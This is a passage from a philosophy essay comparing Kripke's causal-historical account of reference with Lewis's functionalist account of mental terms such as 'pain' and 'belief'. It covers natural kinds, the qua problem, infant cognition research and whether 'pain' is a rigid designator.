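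Kripke has two objections to the natural response, which is to choose a better description, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". The first is that the new description can fail like the old one. If most people now credit Dedekind with the axioms, a speaker with out-of-date beliefs who says "Peano discovered the axioms" would be referring to Dedekind, when in fact he is saying something false about Peano. The second is that the description is circular. People attribute the proof to Gödel by saying "Gödel proved it", and this attributes it to Gödel only if their word "Gödel" already refers to him. If every member of a community used the name for whoever the community credits with the proof, none of them would refer to anybody.

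The epistemic argument applies even when the description is true of the right person. Gödel surely did prove the theorem. But if we had fixed the reference of "Gödel" as whoever proved it, we would know a priori that Gödel proved it if he existed, just as someone who defines the metre by a stick knows without measuring that the stick was a metre long. We don't know this about Gödel a priori, because we need historical evidence to reject the Schmidt story, even though Kripke regards it as a fantasy. So we can't have fixed the reference that way.

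It is unclear how far this argument extends to mental words. Lewis thought that the platitudes about pain seem true just because of what the words mean. We can suppose that Gödel might turn out to have proved nothing. To apply the epistemic argument to "pain", we would also have to be able to suppose that pain might turn out to have none of its usual causes and effects, and Kripke's examples do not show that we can.

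### Baptisms and borrowed names

According to Kripke, a man in the street who can't give a description that singles out Feynman can still refer to him, because a chain of speakers connects them. Feynman's parents named their baby, and the name passed from speaker to speaker until it reached the man, with each speaker intending to keep its reference.

Strawson had already suggested, in a footnote, that one speaker's reference may depend on another's. But he required the speaker to have a description such as "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'", which is a problem because people forget or misremember where they heard a name. Kripke imagines a man who learned "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator, but who now thinks he learned it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. On Strawson's account, the man would refer to the spy. Kripke holds that he refers to the orator, because reference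 depends on the chain of speakers through which he actually got the name, even if he misremembers it.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kripke's causal account breaks with a long tradition in which anyone who understands a name must know what determines its reference. Speakers have no special access to the causal chains that link their words to what they refer to. If "belief" gets its reference through such a chain, we can't discover what it refers to by reflecting on what we mean by it.

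Kripke called his account a picture instead of a theory partly because he knew that a causal chain is not always enough. Suppose a teacher tells his class that George Smith was the first man to square the circle, picking the first name that comes to mind, which happens to be his neighbour's. A causal chain connects the pupils' use of the name with the neighbour, but Kripke doubted that they now have a false belief about the neighbour. He did not try to state conditions that would exclude such cases, saying that he was "sort of too lazy at the moment". He also suspected that no one could analyse reference in terms that do not mention it, and his own account takes for granted that people can intend to keep a name's reference the same. Lewis, however, offered a definition that eliminates the new terms. We can therefore test his account in more detail than Kripke's, which leaves gaps for later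 writers to fill.

One gap in Kripke's account is that it doesn't explain how names sometimes come to refer to something new, since the original baptism can't be altered. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Devitt responded to such problems by stressing that a name usually has many links to its bearer, because people keep using it in the bearer's presence long after the baptism. If a name's recent links all lead to something else, its reference could then change.

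Descriptions still have a place in Kripke's account, mainly at the baptism. His best example is Neptune. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbits of other planets. If he named it before anyone had observed it, he must have used the name for whatever was causing the disturbances. He would then have known a priori that Neptune, if it existed, was causing them. But this was not a necessary truth, because something might have knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, and another body might have disturbed the orbits instead.

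### Gold, water and heat

Kripke thought that words for natural kinds work like names. He imagined discovering that gold is really blue and has looked yellow only because of some peculiarity of the atmosphere around gold mines. The newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. This counts against Immanuel Kant's claim that we need no experience beyond our concept of gold to know that it is a yellow metal. Something can also look like gold without being gold, as iron pyrites (fool's gold) does. Similarly, tigers might turn out to have three legs if an optical illusion had fooled the explorers who described them, and a reptile that looked exactly like a tiger would not be a tiger.

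So a kind may lack the features by which people first recognised it, and something else may have them. A thing belongs to the kind by being the same kind of thing as the original sample. Kripke imagines someone pointing to some items and introducing "gold" as the word for the substance that all of them, or at least nearly all, are made of, which allows for some fool's gold in the sample. He admits that such a ceremony is artificial, since many people may have discovered gold independently.

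The philosopher Scott Soames, in *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*, gives a fuller version for "water". The word is meant to designate the property that explains the most obvious features of nearly all the samples we have come across, such as boiling and freezing at certain temperatures and being drinkable. Speakers can establish this without stating it, by calling certain samples "water" and intending the word to apply to whatever shares that property. Soames also argues that rigidity does not set words like "water" apart, because "square" and "bachelor" are rigid too. "Water" is special because no description in speakers' minds gives its meaning, and because people can introduce it through samples whose nature they do not yet know.

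Kripke uses "heat" for something in the fire or the stove, which physicists have found to be the motion of molecules, and not for the feeling of warmth. People first identified heat as whatever causes a certain sensation, which he calls S. This causal description only fixes the word's reference. Heat could have existed on a planet with no creatures to feel it. People's nerves could also have produced S in response to light, and that light would still not have been heat. Causing S is therefore an accidental property of heat, meaning one it might have lacked.

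This makes "heat" similar to mental words as Lewis describes them, since people used a causal role to pick out something whose nature they did not know. But "heat" then continued to name that thing, even in descriptions of situations where something else has the role. Kripke adds that how we identify such things still matters to us. A blind man can use "light" for the same phenomenon as everybody else, but we may feel that he has lost so much that he has a different concept.

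### No such thing as fool's pain

Kripke denies that "pain" gets its reference in the way "heat" does. People could have picked out a state by something it happens to do, such as making them wince, and left its nature for physiologists to discover, but he thinks we pick out pain by how it feels. We detect heat by a sensation that is distinct from it, whereas we don't detect pain by a further sensation. Anyone who feels exactly what we feel when we are in pain is in pain, and anyone who feels nothing of the kind isn't, so nothing could be pain without feeling that way.

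Kripke also makes the point with a story about the creation of the world. To create heat, God needs only to set molecules moving. To make creatures feel the heat, he must also create them and give them suitable nerves. But once he has created a pain, he has nothing more to do to make it feel painful. Kripke uses this contrast to argue against the claim that pain is a neural state. He also objects that defining pain by its causal role would make it an accident that any particular pain is a pain.

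The words differ in what picks out their referents at the start:

| Word | What picks out the referent | Could the referent have lacked it? | Could something else have had it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Neptune" | disturbing the orbits of certain planets | yes | yes |
| "gold" | being the substance of nearly all the items in a sample | yes | yes |
| "heat" | causing sensation S | yes | yes |
| "pain" | how it feels | no | no |

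Soames rejects what this implies about "heat". He identifies his dog Lilly by looking at her, not by attending to his visual experience and defining her as its cause. Similarly, if he asks himself what he uses "heat" to refer to, he moves closer to the stove and answers, "To that." The sensation is his perception of heat, not a clue from which he infers that heat is there. He argues that the real difference between heat and pain is that we perceive heat, while pain is itself a perception of injury to the body.

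Soames's account of how we notice heat is more plausible than Kripke's. But it does little to undermine what Kripke says about "pain", because Soames agrees that there is no pain without an experience of pain. If Soames is right, neither word got its reference from a description, but heat can still exist when nobody feels it, while pain cannot.

Soames also gives an example that seems to favour Kripke over Lewis. He imagines beings like us except that they detect injuries by something like hearing pleasant music, which gets louder as the injury gets worse. These experiences affect their other mental states and their behaviour much as our pains affect ours. Soames is not confident that such beings feel pain, and if they don't, playing the causal role of pain is not enough to be pain. Lewis could reply that the case is not fully described. If the music makes these beings desperate for it to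 stop, it is unclear in what sense they find it pleasant. If it doesn't, the experience lacks an important part of pain's causal role.

### Neither Lewis's account nor a causal one

On Lewis's account, "pain" names whatever state occupies the pain role, so the feeling is relevant only because the state in that role is the one that feels painful. For Kripke, a state that had this role but did not feel painful would not be pain. Both can agree that Lewis's madman is in pain, but for different reasons. Lewis has to appeal to the role that the madman's state plays in other people, whereas for Kripke it is enough that the madman feels what we feel. On Kripke's account, therefore, killing the rest of the population could not turn the madman's pain into hunger.

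Kripke says that we pick out pain by "the property of being pain itself". He must mean that someone in pain is aware of it directly and can name it without describing it. If the phrase were a description, it would be as useless as his own example of deciding to use "Glunk" for the man I call "Glunk". A description such as "the state that feels like pain" has the same problem, because it uses the word whose reference it is supposed to fix.

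This baptism also doesn't follow the causal-historical pattern. The hidden structure of a sample settled what else counted as gold, but a pain has no hidden structure that could settle what else counts as pain. Chemists could show that some of what we had called gold was pyrites, but on Kripke's view no physiologist could show that some of our most vivid pains were not pains. A causal chain may still connect later speakers with the word. Someone who has never felt pain could presumably use "pain" for what the rest of us feel, as the blind man uses "light", though Kripke does not discuss such a person.

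Direct awareness still leaves open which kind a speaker is naming. A person who names his headache "pain" is also aware of a headache, something unpleasant and a sensation, and he could have been naming any of these kinds. This is the qua problem again, and the fact that pains are essentially painful does not solve it. Something about the speaker must determine that he will apply the word to toothaches but not to itches, and Kripke's later work on rule-following casts doubt on whether any fact about a speaker could do this.

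### "Belief" and "desire"

Kripke says that his point about appearance and reality applies to "pain and other mental phenomena", but his argument depends on states that have a characteristic feel, and it is not clear that beliefs have one. Ben can believe that there is water in the kettle while he is thinking about biscuits, or while he is asleep. His craving for tea may feel like something, but his desire for a pension may go unnoticed for years. Philosophers have not agreed on any feeling that all beliefs share, or that all desires share, so an account of "belief" and "desire" cannot simply rely on "the way it feels", as Kripke's account of "pain" does.

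His other examples suggest several possibilities. "Belief" may be like "Neptune", or like "electricity", which Kripke says people first identified as the cause of certain experimental effects. If so, people introduced "belief" as a word for whatever state has a certain causal role. Soames sketches such roles for belief and desire. Believing something typically leads to behaviour that, if the belief is true, brings about results the person values highly. Desiring something often leads to actions that the person believes will bring it about. This is very close to Lewis's story about the genius who invented inner states to explain behaviour. On Kripke's account, though, later speakers could inherit the word without knowing the description, and the word would still name the same state in possible situations where that state has a different role.

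Alternatively, people may have introduced "belief" through examples, as with "gold", and left the state's nature to be discovered. Or "belief" may not be a kind word. Kripke allows that some general terms, perhaps including "foolish" and "fat", simply express properties, and he doesn't say where psychological words other than sensation words belong. In a footnote he mentions the view that psychological concepts are concepts of functional states, which resembles Lewis's view in defining mental states by what they do. He says he has "little tendency to accept it" and declines to discuss it.

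If "belief" works like "heat" or "gold", a state could do everything we ordinarily expect of a belief and still be only a fool's belief, because it is not the same kind of state as the one people named. If "belief" instead expresses the property of having a state with a certain role, a fool's belief is impossible, since anyone in a state with that role has a belief.

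## Causal accounts of "belief" and "intention" after Kripke

Suppose "belief" works like "gold". Then people attached the word to a kind of state through examples, such as the state of a man who takes an umbrella on a cloudless morning because he has read the forecast. The platitudes of folk psychology help us recognise beliefs, as yellowness helps us recognise gold, but they don't determine what the word refers to, and many of them could be false.

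The best reason to take a causal account of "belief" seriously is that people can disagree a great deal about belief and still seem to be discussing the same thing. A dualist thinks beliefs are states of an immaterial soul and a behaviourist thinks they are dispositions to act, but both seem to be talking about beliefs. Michael and MacLeod (2013), in *Applying the Causal Theory of Reference to Intentional Concepts*, point out that causal theories aim to explain how people manage this.

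Lewis can reply that the dualist and the behaviourist accept most of the same platitudes and disagree only about what occupies the role. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't cover mistakes that everybody shares. If psychologists discovered that beliefs rarely cause the actions they seem to explain, and that people mostly make up their reasons afterwards, many of us would say that we had been wrong about beliefs, just as the newspapers in Kripke's example would report that gold is blue. On Lewis's view, whether "belief" still named anything would depend on how much of folk psychology survived.

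### Lycan's natural kind

William Lycan defended a view of this sort in *Judgement and Justification* (1988) against eliminativists, who argue that folk psychology is so badly mistaken that there are no beliefs. Lycan was willing to give up large parts of folk psychology without concluding that we had stopped talking about belief. He thought the word "belief" "points dimly toward a natural kind that we have not fully grasped" (quoted in Bishop and Stich, *The Flight to Reference*, 1998). He expected psychologists to find that this kind was some sort of information-bearing inner state, possibly with only a few of the properties that common sense gives to beliefs.

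Lycan modelled his proposal on Putnam's causal account of "water" and "tiger", which is much like Kripke's, but he also had a fairly definite idea of what the kind would turn out to be. According to Devitt (1990), in *On Removing Puzzles about Belief Ascription*, Lycan took believing to be a functional relation between a person and a "mental sentence", a representation in the head with the same sorts of grammatical and semantic properties as an ordinary sentence. The way the person stores the sentence makes it a belief rather than a desire. This view is close enough to Lewis's that the two could agree about what is going on in Ben when he believes there is water in the kettle. But Lewis thought the meaning of "belief" specifies the role, whereas for Lycan the role is part of an empirical hypothesis. If the hypothesis were wrong, "belief" would still refer to whatever kind of state the word's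 causal history leads back to.

Bishop and Stich object that Lycan never showed that the relation he favours is reference. Reference must connect "belief" with all and only beliefs. A causal chain may well run from our use of the word to some inner state, but we need a reason to think that the state is a belief. They make the same complaint about philosophers who rely on Lewis's relation, so the objection doesn't favour descriptivism. But it does show that Lycan needs to explain in more detail how people first attached the word to its samples, because nobody can hold up a belief the way someone could have held up a nugget and called it gold.

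### How infants could make contact with other minds

Michael and MacLeod try to supply this detail, though for concepts rather than words. They focus on our concepts of intentional states, which are states that are about something, such as beliefs, emotions and intentions. They compare an infant to a scientist who uses an instrument to stay in contact with something that nobody yet understands. The infant's instruments are its own bodily responses to other people. If one baby's crying makes another baby cry, the first baby's distress has caused a change in the second, who needs no theory of distress to respond this way.

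Something similar seems to happen with ordinary objects. Michael and MacLeod cite a study by Fei Xu and Susan Carey in which ten-month-olds showed renewed interest when a yellow duck turned into two objects, but not when it turned into a white ball. The philosopher Ruth Millikan takes such results to show that a child can keep track of a thing without yet associating any fixed properties with it.

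Michael and MacLeod set three conditions that a bodily response must meet to fix the reference of a concept:

1. The response must interact causally with other people's intentional states early in the concept's development. At first it may detect only the behaviour that a state produces, so long as it evolved to detect that behaviour as a stand-in for the state.
2. It must stay in place, doing much the same job, for long enough that the child can go on using it.
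3. The child must treat it as a source of information about an intentional state, and so must assume that something lies behind the behaviour.

Michael and MacLeod's first candidate is mimicry. People mimic others from their first year into adulthood, although researchers dispute reports of imitation in newborns. At about 14 months, infants copy only those features of an action that matter to its goal. By 18 months, they can imitate actions they have seen an adult begin but not complete. Michael and MacLeod take this as evidence that the infants are responding to an intention they assume is causing the movement. The movements also carry some information about the intention. In one experiment, people grasped a cup differently depending on whether they meant to drink from it or offer it to someone, and observers could see the difference.

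Emotional contagion starts even earlier. Within minutes of birth, babies cry in response to other babies' crying. At around six months, infants and their caregivers take turns expressing the same emotion in different ways. By around nine months, an infant who sees a caregiver react to an object with fear or disgust will treat that object as dangerous or disgusting. The infant has therefore picked up both which emotion the caregiver is expressing and what it is about.

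The third candidate is gaze following, which appears by six months at the latest. Eight-month-olds follow an adult's gaze selectively when her intention is unclear, for instance when she is playing with an object and suddenly cups her hands over it. At nine months, infants hold objects up for others to see and look back and forth between the object and the other person's eyes. Michael and MacLeod admit that the earliest gaze following may be a reflex, with no understanding that the adult is attending to anything.

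All three responses become more sophisticated as children learn more. From about 18 months, children begin to comfort people in distress, which suggests that they can tell another person's emotion from the one it causes in them. One study found that adults mimicked the expressions of people they were cooperating with but responded to competitors with the opposite expressions. Michael and MacLeod compare this with scientists who improve their instruments as their theories improve. On their account, descriptions such as "people look for things where they last saw them" help children use and extend a reference they already have, but don't establish it.

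This account has an advantage over Lycan's, because it doesn't require anyone to have baptised belief. Each of us makes contact with other people's mental states in infancy, by much the same means, and later attaches the words we hear to the concepts we have formed. Michael and MacLeod say little about that last step, but it doesn't seem especially mysterious.

The first two conditions are fairly easy to meet, because they require only a lasting response with the right causes. The third is more demanding, and it brings back something like a description. A child who assumes that an unobserved state is causing what she sees thinks of that state as the cause of the behaviour, even if she couldn't put this into words. Michael and MacLeod could reply that she need only act as though there were such a cause. But their best evidence for the third condition, from the 14- and 18-month-olds, is evidence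 that infants already distinguish an intention from the movement it produces.

A more serious limitation is that none of the three responses is specifically to belief. A toddler watching Ben cross the kitchen can tell from his gaze what he is looking at and from his reach what he is trying to get, but it is much harder to tell from his body that he believes there is water in the kettle.

For belief, Michael and MacLeod discuss experiments in which infants watch someone who may have a false belief. Children don't pass spoken tests of this kind until after the age of four, but studies that measure where and for how long infants look suggest some sensitivity to false beliefs as early as 11 months. In one experiment with 15-month-olds, a person with her back turned operated an apparatus that moved a ball from one bucket to another. The infants expected her to know where the ball was, although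 she had not seen it move. In another, 18-month-olds changed their expectations if somebody told the person that the ball had moved, but not if the speaker only said that they liked the ball.

Michael and MacLeod conclude that infants may refer to beliefs years before they can describe them. Other researchers think infants have only learned complicated rules about how people behave. Michael and MacLeod reply that this explanation becomes harder to defend as experiments show infants responding to more kinds of evidence that a person might have. If the other researchers are right, infants are in contact only with behaviour, and something else, probably a description they learn later, must connect their word "belief" with the mental state behind it. The causal account is therefore better supported for "intention" and for words for emotions than for "belief".

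### Which kind was the sample a sample of?

Even perfect causal contact with Ben's belief would not determine what "belief" refers to, because the qua problem, which Devitt raised in 1981, arises here too. Ben's state is at once a brain state, a state with a certain function, and a mental state. Suppose, for simplicity, that all human believers share one neural structure, and that all mammals with anything like beliefs share a broader one. The table shows, for each kind, what else would be a belief if the word named that kind.

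| Kind to which Ben's state belongs | Ben's desire for tea | A dog's state that functions like Ben's | A Martian's state that functions like Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural state of human believers | no | no | no |
| Neural state of mammalian believers | no | yes | no |
| State with a certain function | no | yes | yes |
| Mental state of any sort | yes | yes | yes |

More samples would help, particularly samples of what the word does not apply to. Kuukkanen describes a theory of this type by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in which sets of similar and dissimilar things fix a term's reference. Children learn to contrast believing with wanting, which rules out the last row. People also say that dogs believe things, which rules out the first. They may say the same of parrots, but that only replaces the second row with a still broader neural kind. As long as every sample comes from an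 animal with a brain, we can't tell from the samples, however many we have, whether we named something neural or something functional.

Evolution also doesn't settle whether "belief" and "intention" refer to neural states or to functions. It may well have given infants responses that track whatever in other people made their behaviour predictable. But our ancestors met only creatures in which the neural state and the function occurred together, so natural selection couldn't have favoured tracking one over the other.

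Hensel (2025), in *Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach*, argues that science gives little support to the hope that the world contains a single correct system of kinds, in which "belief" names the one at the right level. On the strict view that many philosophers drew from Kripke and Putnam, natural kinds have sharp boundaries, fit into a unique hierarchy, and owe their properties to the kinds below them. Hensel doubts that scientists have discovered any kinds that meet all these conditions. Biologists, for example, use more than twenty concepts of species, which divide up living things differently.

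Weaker definitions of "natural kind" include more. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi counts as a natural kind any set of properties whose occurring together causes further properties to occur. Belief could well qualify, but so could several similar, overlapping kinds. Hensel concludes that we can't first attach a word to a kind and then discover what that kind is, unless we already know enough about the area to solve the qua problem.

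Philosophers also disagree about whether belief is a natural kind. According to Horowitz's *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation*, Krzysztof Posłajko thinks that our ordinary concept of belief is a concept of something natural, but that beliefs, although they exist, don't form a natural kind. *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko's reply to his critics, discusses the alternative that beliefs are socially constructed natural kinds. If Posłajko is right that beliefs don't form a natural kind, the comparison with "gold" fails even if everyone who uses the word "belief" is in causal contact with plenty of examples.

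A speaker could solve the qua problem by using the word for whatever state does a certain job, or for whatever neural structure does it. But then a description helps to fix the reference, and if it describes a job, it looks much like one of Lewis's causal roles. Without such a description, "belief" may be indeterminate between a neural kind and a functional one. This would be moderate indeterminacy for Ben and his neighbours, since they would have the same beliefs on either reading, but there would be no answer to whether the Martian has beliefs.

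### Phlogiston and oxygen

A simple causal account also makes it too hard for a word to fail to refer. Chemists once used "phlogiston" for the supposed cause of what they observed when things burned, and oxygen is among the real causes of those observations. If a word refers to whatever causes the events people introduced it to explain, then "phlogiston" referred to oxygen, and the chemists who believed in phlogiston were only wrong about what it was like. Michael and MacLeod present this as a standard difficulty and note that scientists would not generally accept that conclusion.

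Stephen Stich once tried to collect such judgments about reference. Cohnitz (2007), in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?*, describes how Stich told people what Democritus had said about atoms, or Mendel about genes, and what modern scientists say, then asked whether the earlier thinker was referring to the same things. He gave up after about a hundred responses because people agreed so little that he could find no principle behind their answers. An informal pilot study can't establish much, but this one suggests that philosophers shouldn't rest their case on what seems obvious to them about one old word.

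The same difficulty arises for words other than "phlogiston". Hensel's example is the choleric personality, a category from the theory that bodily fluids called humours determine people's health and character. That theory dominated medicine for over a thousand years, and the category supported many predictions. If a theory's being false never prevents its words from referring to whatever caused the observations, it is hard to see why "choleric" wouldn't name a real kind of person. Similarly, "belief" would refer to whatever makes Ben walk to the kettle, even if that state represented nothing and had no connection with what he wanted. Lycan was right that we can be wrong about beliefs, but presumably a state that lacked both of those features wouldn't be a belief.

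Michael and MacLeod reply that evolution has equipped infants with responses that reliably keep them in contact with other people's intentional states or with signs of them, whereas the early chemists were guessing about something unfamiliar. This makes it more likely that infants are tracking something real and important. It doesn't show that they are tracking belief, since evolution would have favoured any response that helped them anticipate behaviour, whatever was producing the behaviour. Michael and MacLeod say that a full answer would need criteria for when a concept has lost its old reference, but they don't offer any.

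Hensel thinks the same weakness has damaged the debate about whether beliefs are real. When critics argue that nothing in the head has some feature that people attribute to beliefs, defenders can always say that the feature was never essential. For example, we ordinarily assume that a person has a single representation of each thing he believes, which affects both what he says and what he does. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold instead that people store beliefs in separate places. Someone could store the belief that Marty loves cheesecake in one part of the brain and the belief that Marty hates it in another, and each could affect different actions.

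They may be right, and Hensel agrees that their view can help to explain the evidence. But he objects that after enough such concessions, little is left of the claim that beliefs are real. He recommends putting "belief" back among the psychological laws in which it occurs, which gives descriptions more importance again.

### Hybrid theories and Lewis

Several philosophers of science had already defended causal-descriptive theories, which combine causes with descriptions. Michael and MacLeod name Berent Enç, Robert Nola, Frederick Kroon (in a 1985 paper) and Stathis Psillos. They all hold that even scientists without a proper theory of a phenomenon suppose that something causes it, and describe how that thing could produce what they observe. A term keeps its reference through a change of theory only if scientists retain the parts of this description that do most to guide their explanations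 and hypotheses, though they can replace the rest.

Hybrid theories give a better result for "phlogiston". An important part of the description was that burning things release phlogiston, which explained why they burned. Oxygen combines with burning things instead, so it doesn't fit the description, and "phlogiston" failed to refer. The description also helps with the qua problem, because it indicates which of the many causes of burning the chemists had in mind.

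For "belief", the important part might be that a belief is an inner state that represents how things are and combines with desires to produce action. If such states exist, the word refers to them, even if they are fragmented or people report them badly. If none exist, the word refers to nothing, like "phlogiston". Deciding which parts are important is harder for folk psychology than for chemistry, though, because ordinary speakers are not running a research programme. One speaker might think it essential that beliefs guide action, while another insists that the believer be able to say what he believes.

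This position is now very close to that of Lewis, who came to accept imperfect fits and had considered giving some platitudes more weight than others. If he gave nearly all the weight to the connection between belief, desire and action, he could accept most of what Lycan wanted to say. Lycan's phrase "information-bearing inner state" would serve as a rough first description. Lewis and Lycan would both still face the trade-off Lewis noticed in 1970, because such a weak description is more likely to fit several things.

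Hybrid theories also require the referent to have caused what people observed. This could matter a great deal for an undiscovered particle, since something in a distant galaxy might fit the description equally well. It matters much less for "belief". Whatever occupies the role of belief in Ben affects his behaviour, which affects his daughter when she sees it. She could hardly be right to describe the state as the cause of his behaviour without being in causal contact with it.

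Hybrid theories and Lewis's theory still disagree about how "belief" refers after a description has fixed its reference. On a hybrid theory, people can borrow the word's reference from other speakers without knowing the description, as they do with "Feynman". If the description picked out a neural kind, "belief" continues to refer to that kind, so a Martian with a different kind of inner state playing the same role would have no beliefs. For Lewis, "belief" refers to whatever state plays the role, which is one state in a human and another in the Martian.

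## Whether "pain" names the same state in every possible situation

On Lewis's account, some other state might have played the role of pain in humans, and when we describe such a situation, "pain" refers to that state. Kripke thought that "pain" refers to the same thing in every possible situation, and he used this to argue that pain is not a brain state.

### Kripke's argument

Kripke's target is the claim that pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. He admitted that he knew virtually nothing about C-fibres, but the argument would be the same for any other physical state:

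1. "Pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" are both rigid designators.
2. An identity between two rigid designators is necessary if it is true.
3. It seems that C-fibre stimulation could have occurred without pain, and pain without C-fibre stimulation.
4. We can't explain this appearance away, as we can for heat and the motion of molecules.
5. Therefore, pain is not C-fibre stimulation.

Premise 2 follows from the definition of rigidity. If two rigid terms both name x, each names x in every situation where it names anything, so they can never name different things. Two descriptions that name the same thing, however, could have named different things. The first Postmaster General was the inventor of bifocals, but Franklin could have run the post office without inventing anything. Many identity theorists had modelled their view on cases like this. They agreed that C-fibre stimulation could have occurred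 without pain but held that the two were identical, which is a contradiction if both terms are rigid.

Kripke supports premise 4 by contrasting heat with pain. *Materialism and Qualia* explains that when people think they are imagining heat without molecular motion, they are really imagining something else that affects our senses as heat does. Kripke thought we couldn't explain away the case of pain like this, because pain and the feeling of pain are the same thing. But he said that the failure of the usual explanation was "no proof that no moves are available".

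Soames thinks identity theorists have another reply. We couldn't have known that heat is molecular motion without investigating, so we can coherently conceive of its being something else. We can easily mistake what we can conceive of for what could really have happened. Soames can conceive of his dog Lilly not being an animal, although she couldn't have existed without being one. When he does, he is supposing something impossible about Lilly herself, not thinking of a robot that looks like her. An identity theorist can say that we likewise suppose something impossible about pain itself when we conceive of it without C-fibre stimulation.

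Soames is right that the appearance of contingency doesn't have to come from confusing a thing with the sensation it causes. But an identity theorist who answers Kripke this way, and still treats both terms as rigid, has to hold that nothing could be in pain without C-fibres. That excludes Lewis's Martian, so Lewis had to rely on a different reply.

### Contingent identity without contingent self-identity

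Lewis denied that "pain" is rigid. He agreed that everything is necessarily identical with itself. But if "pain" means "the state that occupies the pain role", it is contingent which state the word picks out, and therefore whether "Pain is C-fibre stimulation" is true. Krakowski (1981), in *Current Issues in the Mind/Body Problem*, discusses Lewis's comparison of "pain" with "the winning number". If 17 wins the raffle, the winning number might have been 137, but this doesn't mean that 17 might have been 137.

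Lewis can therefore accept that C-fibre stimulation might have occurred without pain. He would describe a situation in which C-fibre stimulation has a different causal role, and another state has the causes and effects of pain. Since he thinks this could have happened, he does not need to explain away the appearance that it could.

However, this doesn't cover everything Kripke had in mind. He thought God could have made creatures that felt C-fibre stimulation as a tickle, as warmth, or not at all. If we add that the stimulation keeps all its usual causes and effects, including the wincing and the complaints, Lewis has to say that these creatures are in pain. He held that any possible world physically just like ours is also mentally just like ours, unless it contains fundamental properties that are alien to ours. Kripke also thought a materialist must hold that the mental facts follow necessarily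 from the physical facts, but he had seen no convincing argument that they do. This disagreement doesn't depend on whether "pain" is rigid.

### Could you tell the two situations apart?

Lewis reported that he simply didn't share Kripke's intuition that "pain" is rigid. In 1994 he also gave an argument against it, which we can set out using a toothache:

1. Yesterday you had a severe toothache. You were in the state that actually occupies the pain role, which we can call C, and people call that state "pain".
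2. Now consider a situation in which a different state, D, occupies the pain role, and you were in D. Everything else is as similar as possible.
3. You couldn't distinguish these two situations, at least not without laborious investigation.
4. If "pain" is rigid, it names C in both situations, so in the second you were not in pain.
5. But anyone can easily distinguish being in severe pain from not being in pain.
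6. Therefore, "pain" is not rigid.

Step 3 is plausible because the pain role includes so much. In his postscript to the paper on mad and Martian pain, Lewis says that the role includes making us judge that we are in pain and letting us recognise pain when it returns. In the second situation, D does all this, so you would hold your jaw, ring the dentist, and think this was as bad as last time.

Lewis imagined an opponent who replies that whether you could tell the situations apart depends on what C is. If C is a special nonphysical state, you could, because in the second situation you would lack it. If C is physical, you couldn't, since otherwise neurophysiology would be much easier than it is. The opponent then insists that "pain" is rigid and concludes that materialism is false. Lewis noted that these words were not Kripke's. He answered that he couldn't see what C's being physical or nonphysical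 had to do with whether anyone could tell the situations apart. He thought that talk of pain's "phenomenal character" did not help, because it either assumed some disputed doctrine or merely repeated that pain is an experience.

There is a better reply on Kripke's behalf. Pelman points out in *Metaphysics of Pain; Semantics of 'Pain'* that Lewis assumes D is a different type of state from C even though the two feel the same. Kripke would not grant this, because he thinks that whatever feels like pain is pain. If D feels like pain, then C and D are the same type of state as far as the word "pain" is concerned, so "pain" can be rigid and still apply in both situations. Lewis would need a separate argument that feeling the same is not enough to make them the same type, and he doesn't give one.

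If D instead plays the role of pain but doesn't feel like pain, Kripke can say that the two situations are very different for you, since only one of them hurts. In the other, you would ring the dentist about an agony you didn't feel, while sincerely believing that you felt it. This is hard to accept, but Lewis hasn't shown that it is impossible. He may not have expected to, since he remarked that philosophical arguments are hardly ever incontrovertible and that their purpose is to help explain a position, not to force people to agree.

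Pelman concludes that we can't settle whether "pain" is rigid. On both accounts, he argues, the word applies in every possible situation to all and only the states that feel like pain. Kripke takes these states to be of one type, which makes the word rigid, while Lewis takes them to be of several types, which makes it non-rigid. But the two accounts' agreement is partly verbal. On Pelman's reading, Lewis holds that feeling like pain just is occupying the pain role, which Kripke denies, so they could still disagree about whether a particular creature was in pain.

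### Pain and being in pain

Even if "pain" names one state in you and another in a Martian, you and the Martian still seem to share something when you are both in pain. Lewis agreed, and called it the property of being in pain. A creature has this property in a possible situation if it is in the state that occupies the pain role for its kind in that situation. Lewis allowed that "being in pain" can rigidly designate this property, even though "pain" is not a rigid designator.

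Lewis had already drawn this distinction in 1966, before Kripke's lectures, in a passage that Krakowski quotes. Lewis's socks were blue, but "the colour of Lewis's socks" does not mean "blue", because he might have worn red ones. Similarly, C-fibre stimulation may be the state that occupies the pain role, but being in whatever state occupies that role is a different property from having one's C-fibres stimulated.

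Lewis refused to call the shared property "pain" because pain causes things, and he thought that the shared property doesn't. To have that property is to be a human in one state, or a Martian in another, or a member of some other possible species in yet another, and so on without end. He compared it with meat fried in Footscray. The frying cooked the meat, and it would be absurd to add a second cause, that the meat was either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora. In the same way, C-fibre stimulation makes you wince, and if we said that the shared property of being in pain did so too, we would be counting the same cause twice.

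Many functionalists use "pain" for the shared property and say that C-fibre stimulation realises it. Lewis thought they had the right properties in mind and had only misnamed them. But the choice of name affects Kripke's argument. If "pain" names the shared property, it is rigid, and Kripke is right that pain is not C-fibre stimulation. A materialist could accept this, because every creature that has the property might still have it by being in some physical state. To refute this materialist, Kripke would have to show that a creature could have the shared property and feel nothing.

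The distinction also affects Soames's suggestion that "pain" may not be rigid. He defines pain as an internal perceptual state that has the function of detecting injury and typically plays the pain role. He infers that "pain" could have designated the stimulation of slightly different fibres, since evolution could have given them this role. But he also says that a state of this sort is what all creatures in pain have in common. If "pain" names that common state, the word is rigid, and evolution could have changed only which fibres realise the state.

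### Could this very headache have been painless?

Kripke also objected to what causal-role theories imply about particular pains. On these theories, a brain state that has the role of pain could have lacked that role. So if your headache is a brain state, it could have existed without being a pain, or even without being mental. Kripke called this "self-evidently absurd". Franklin could have existed without being an inventor, but Kripke found it quite implausible that a sensation could have existed without being a sensation.

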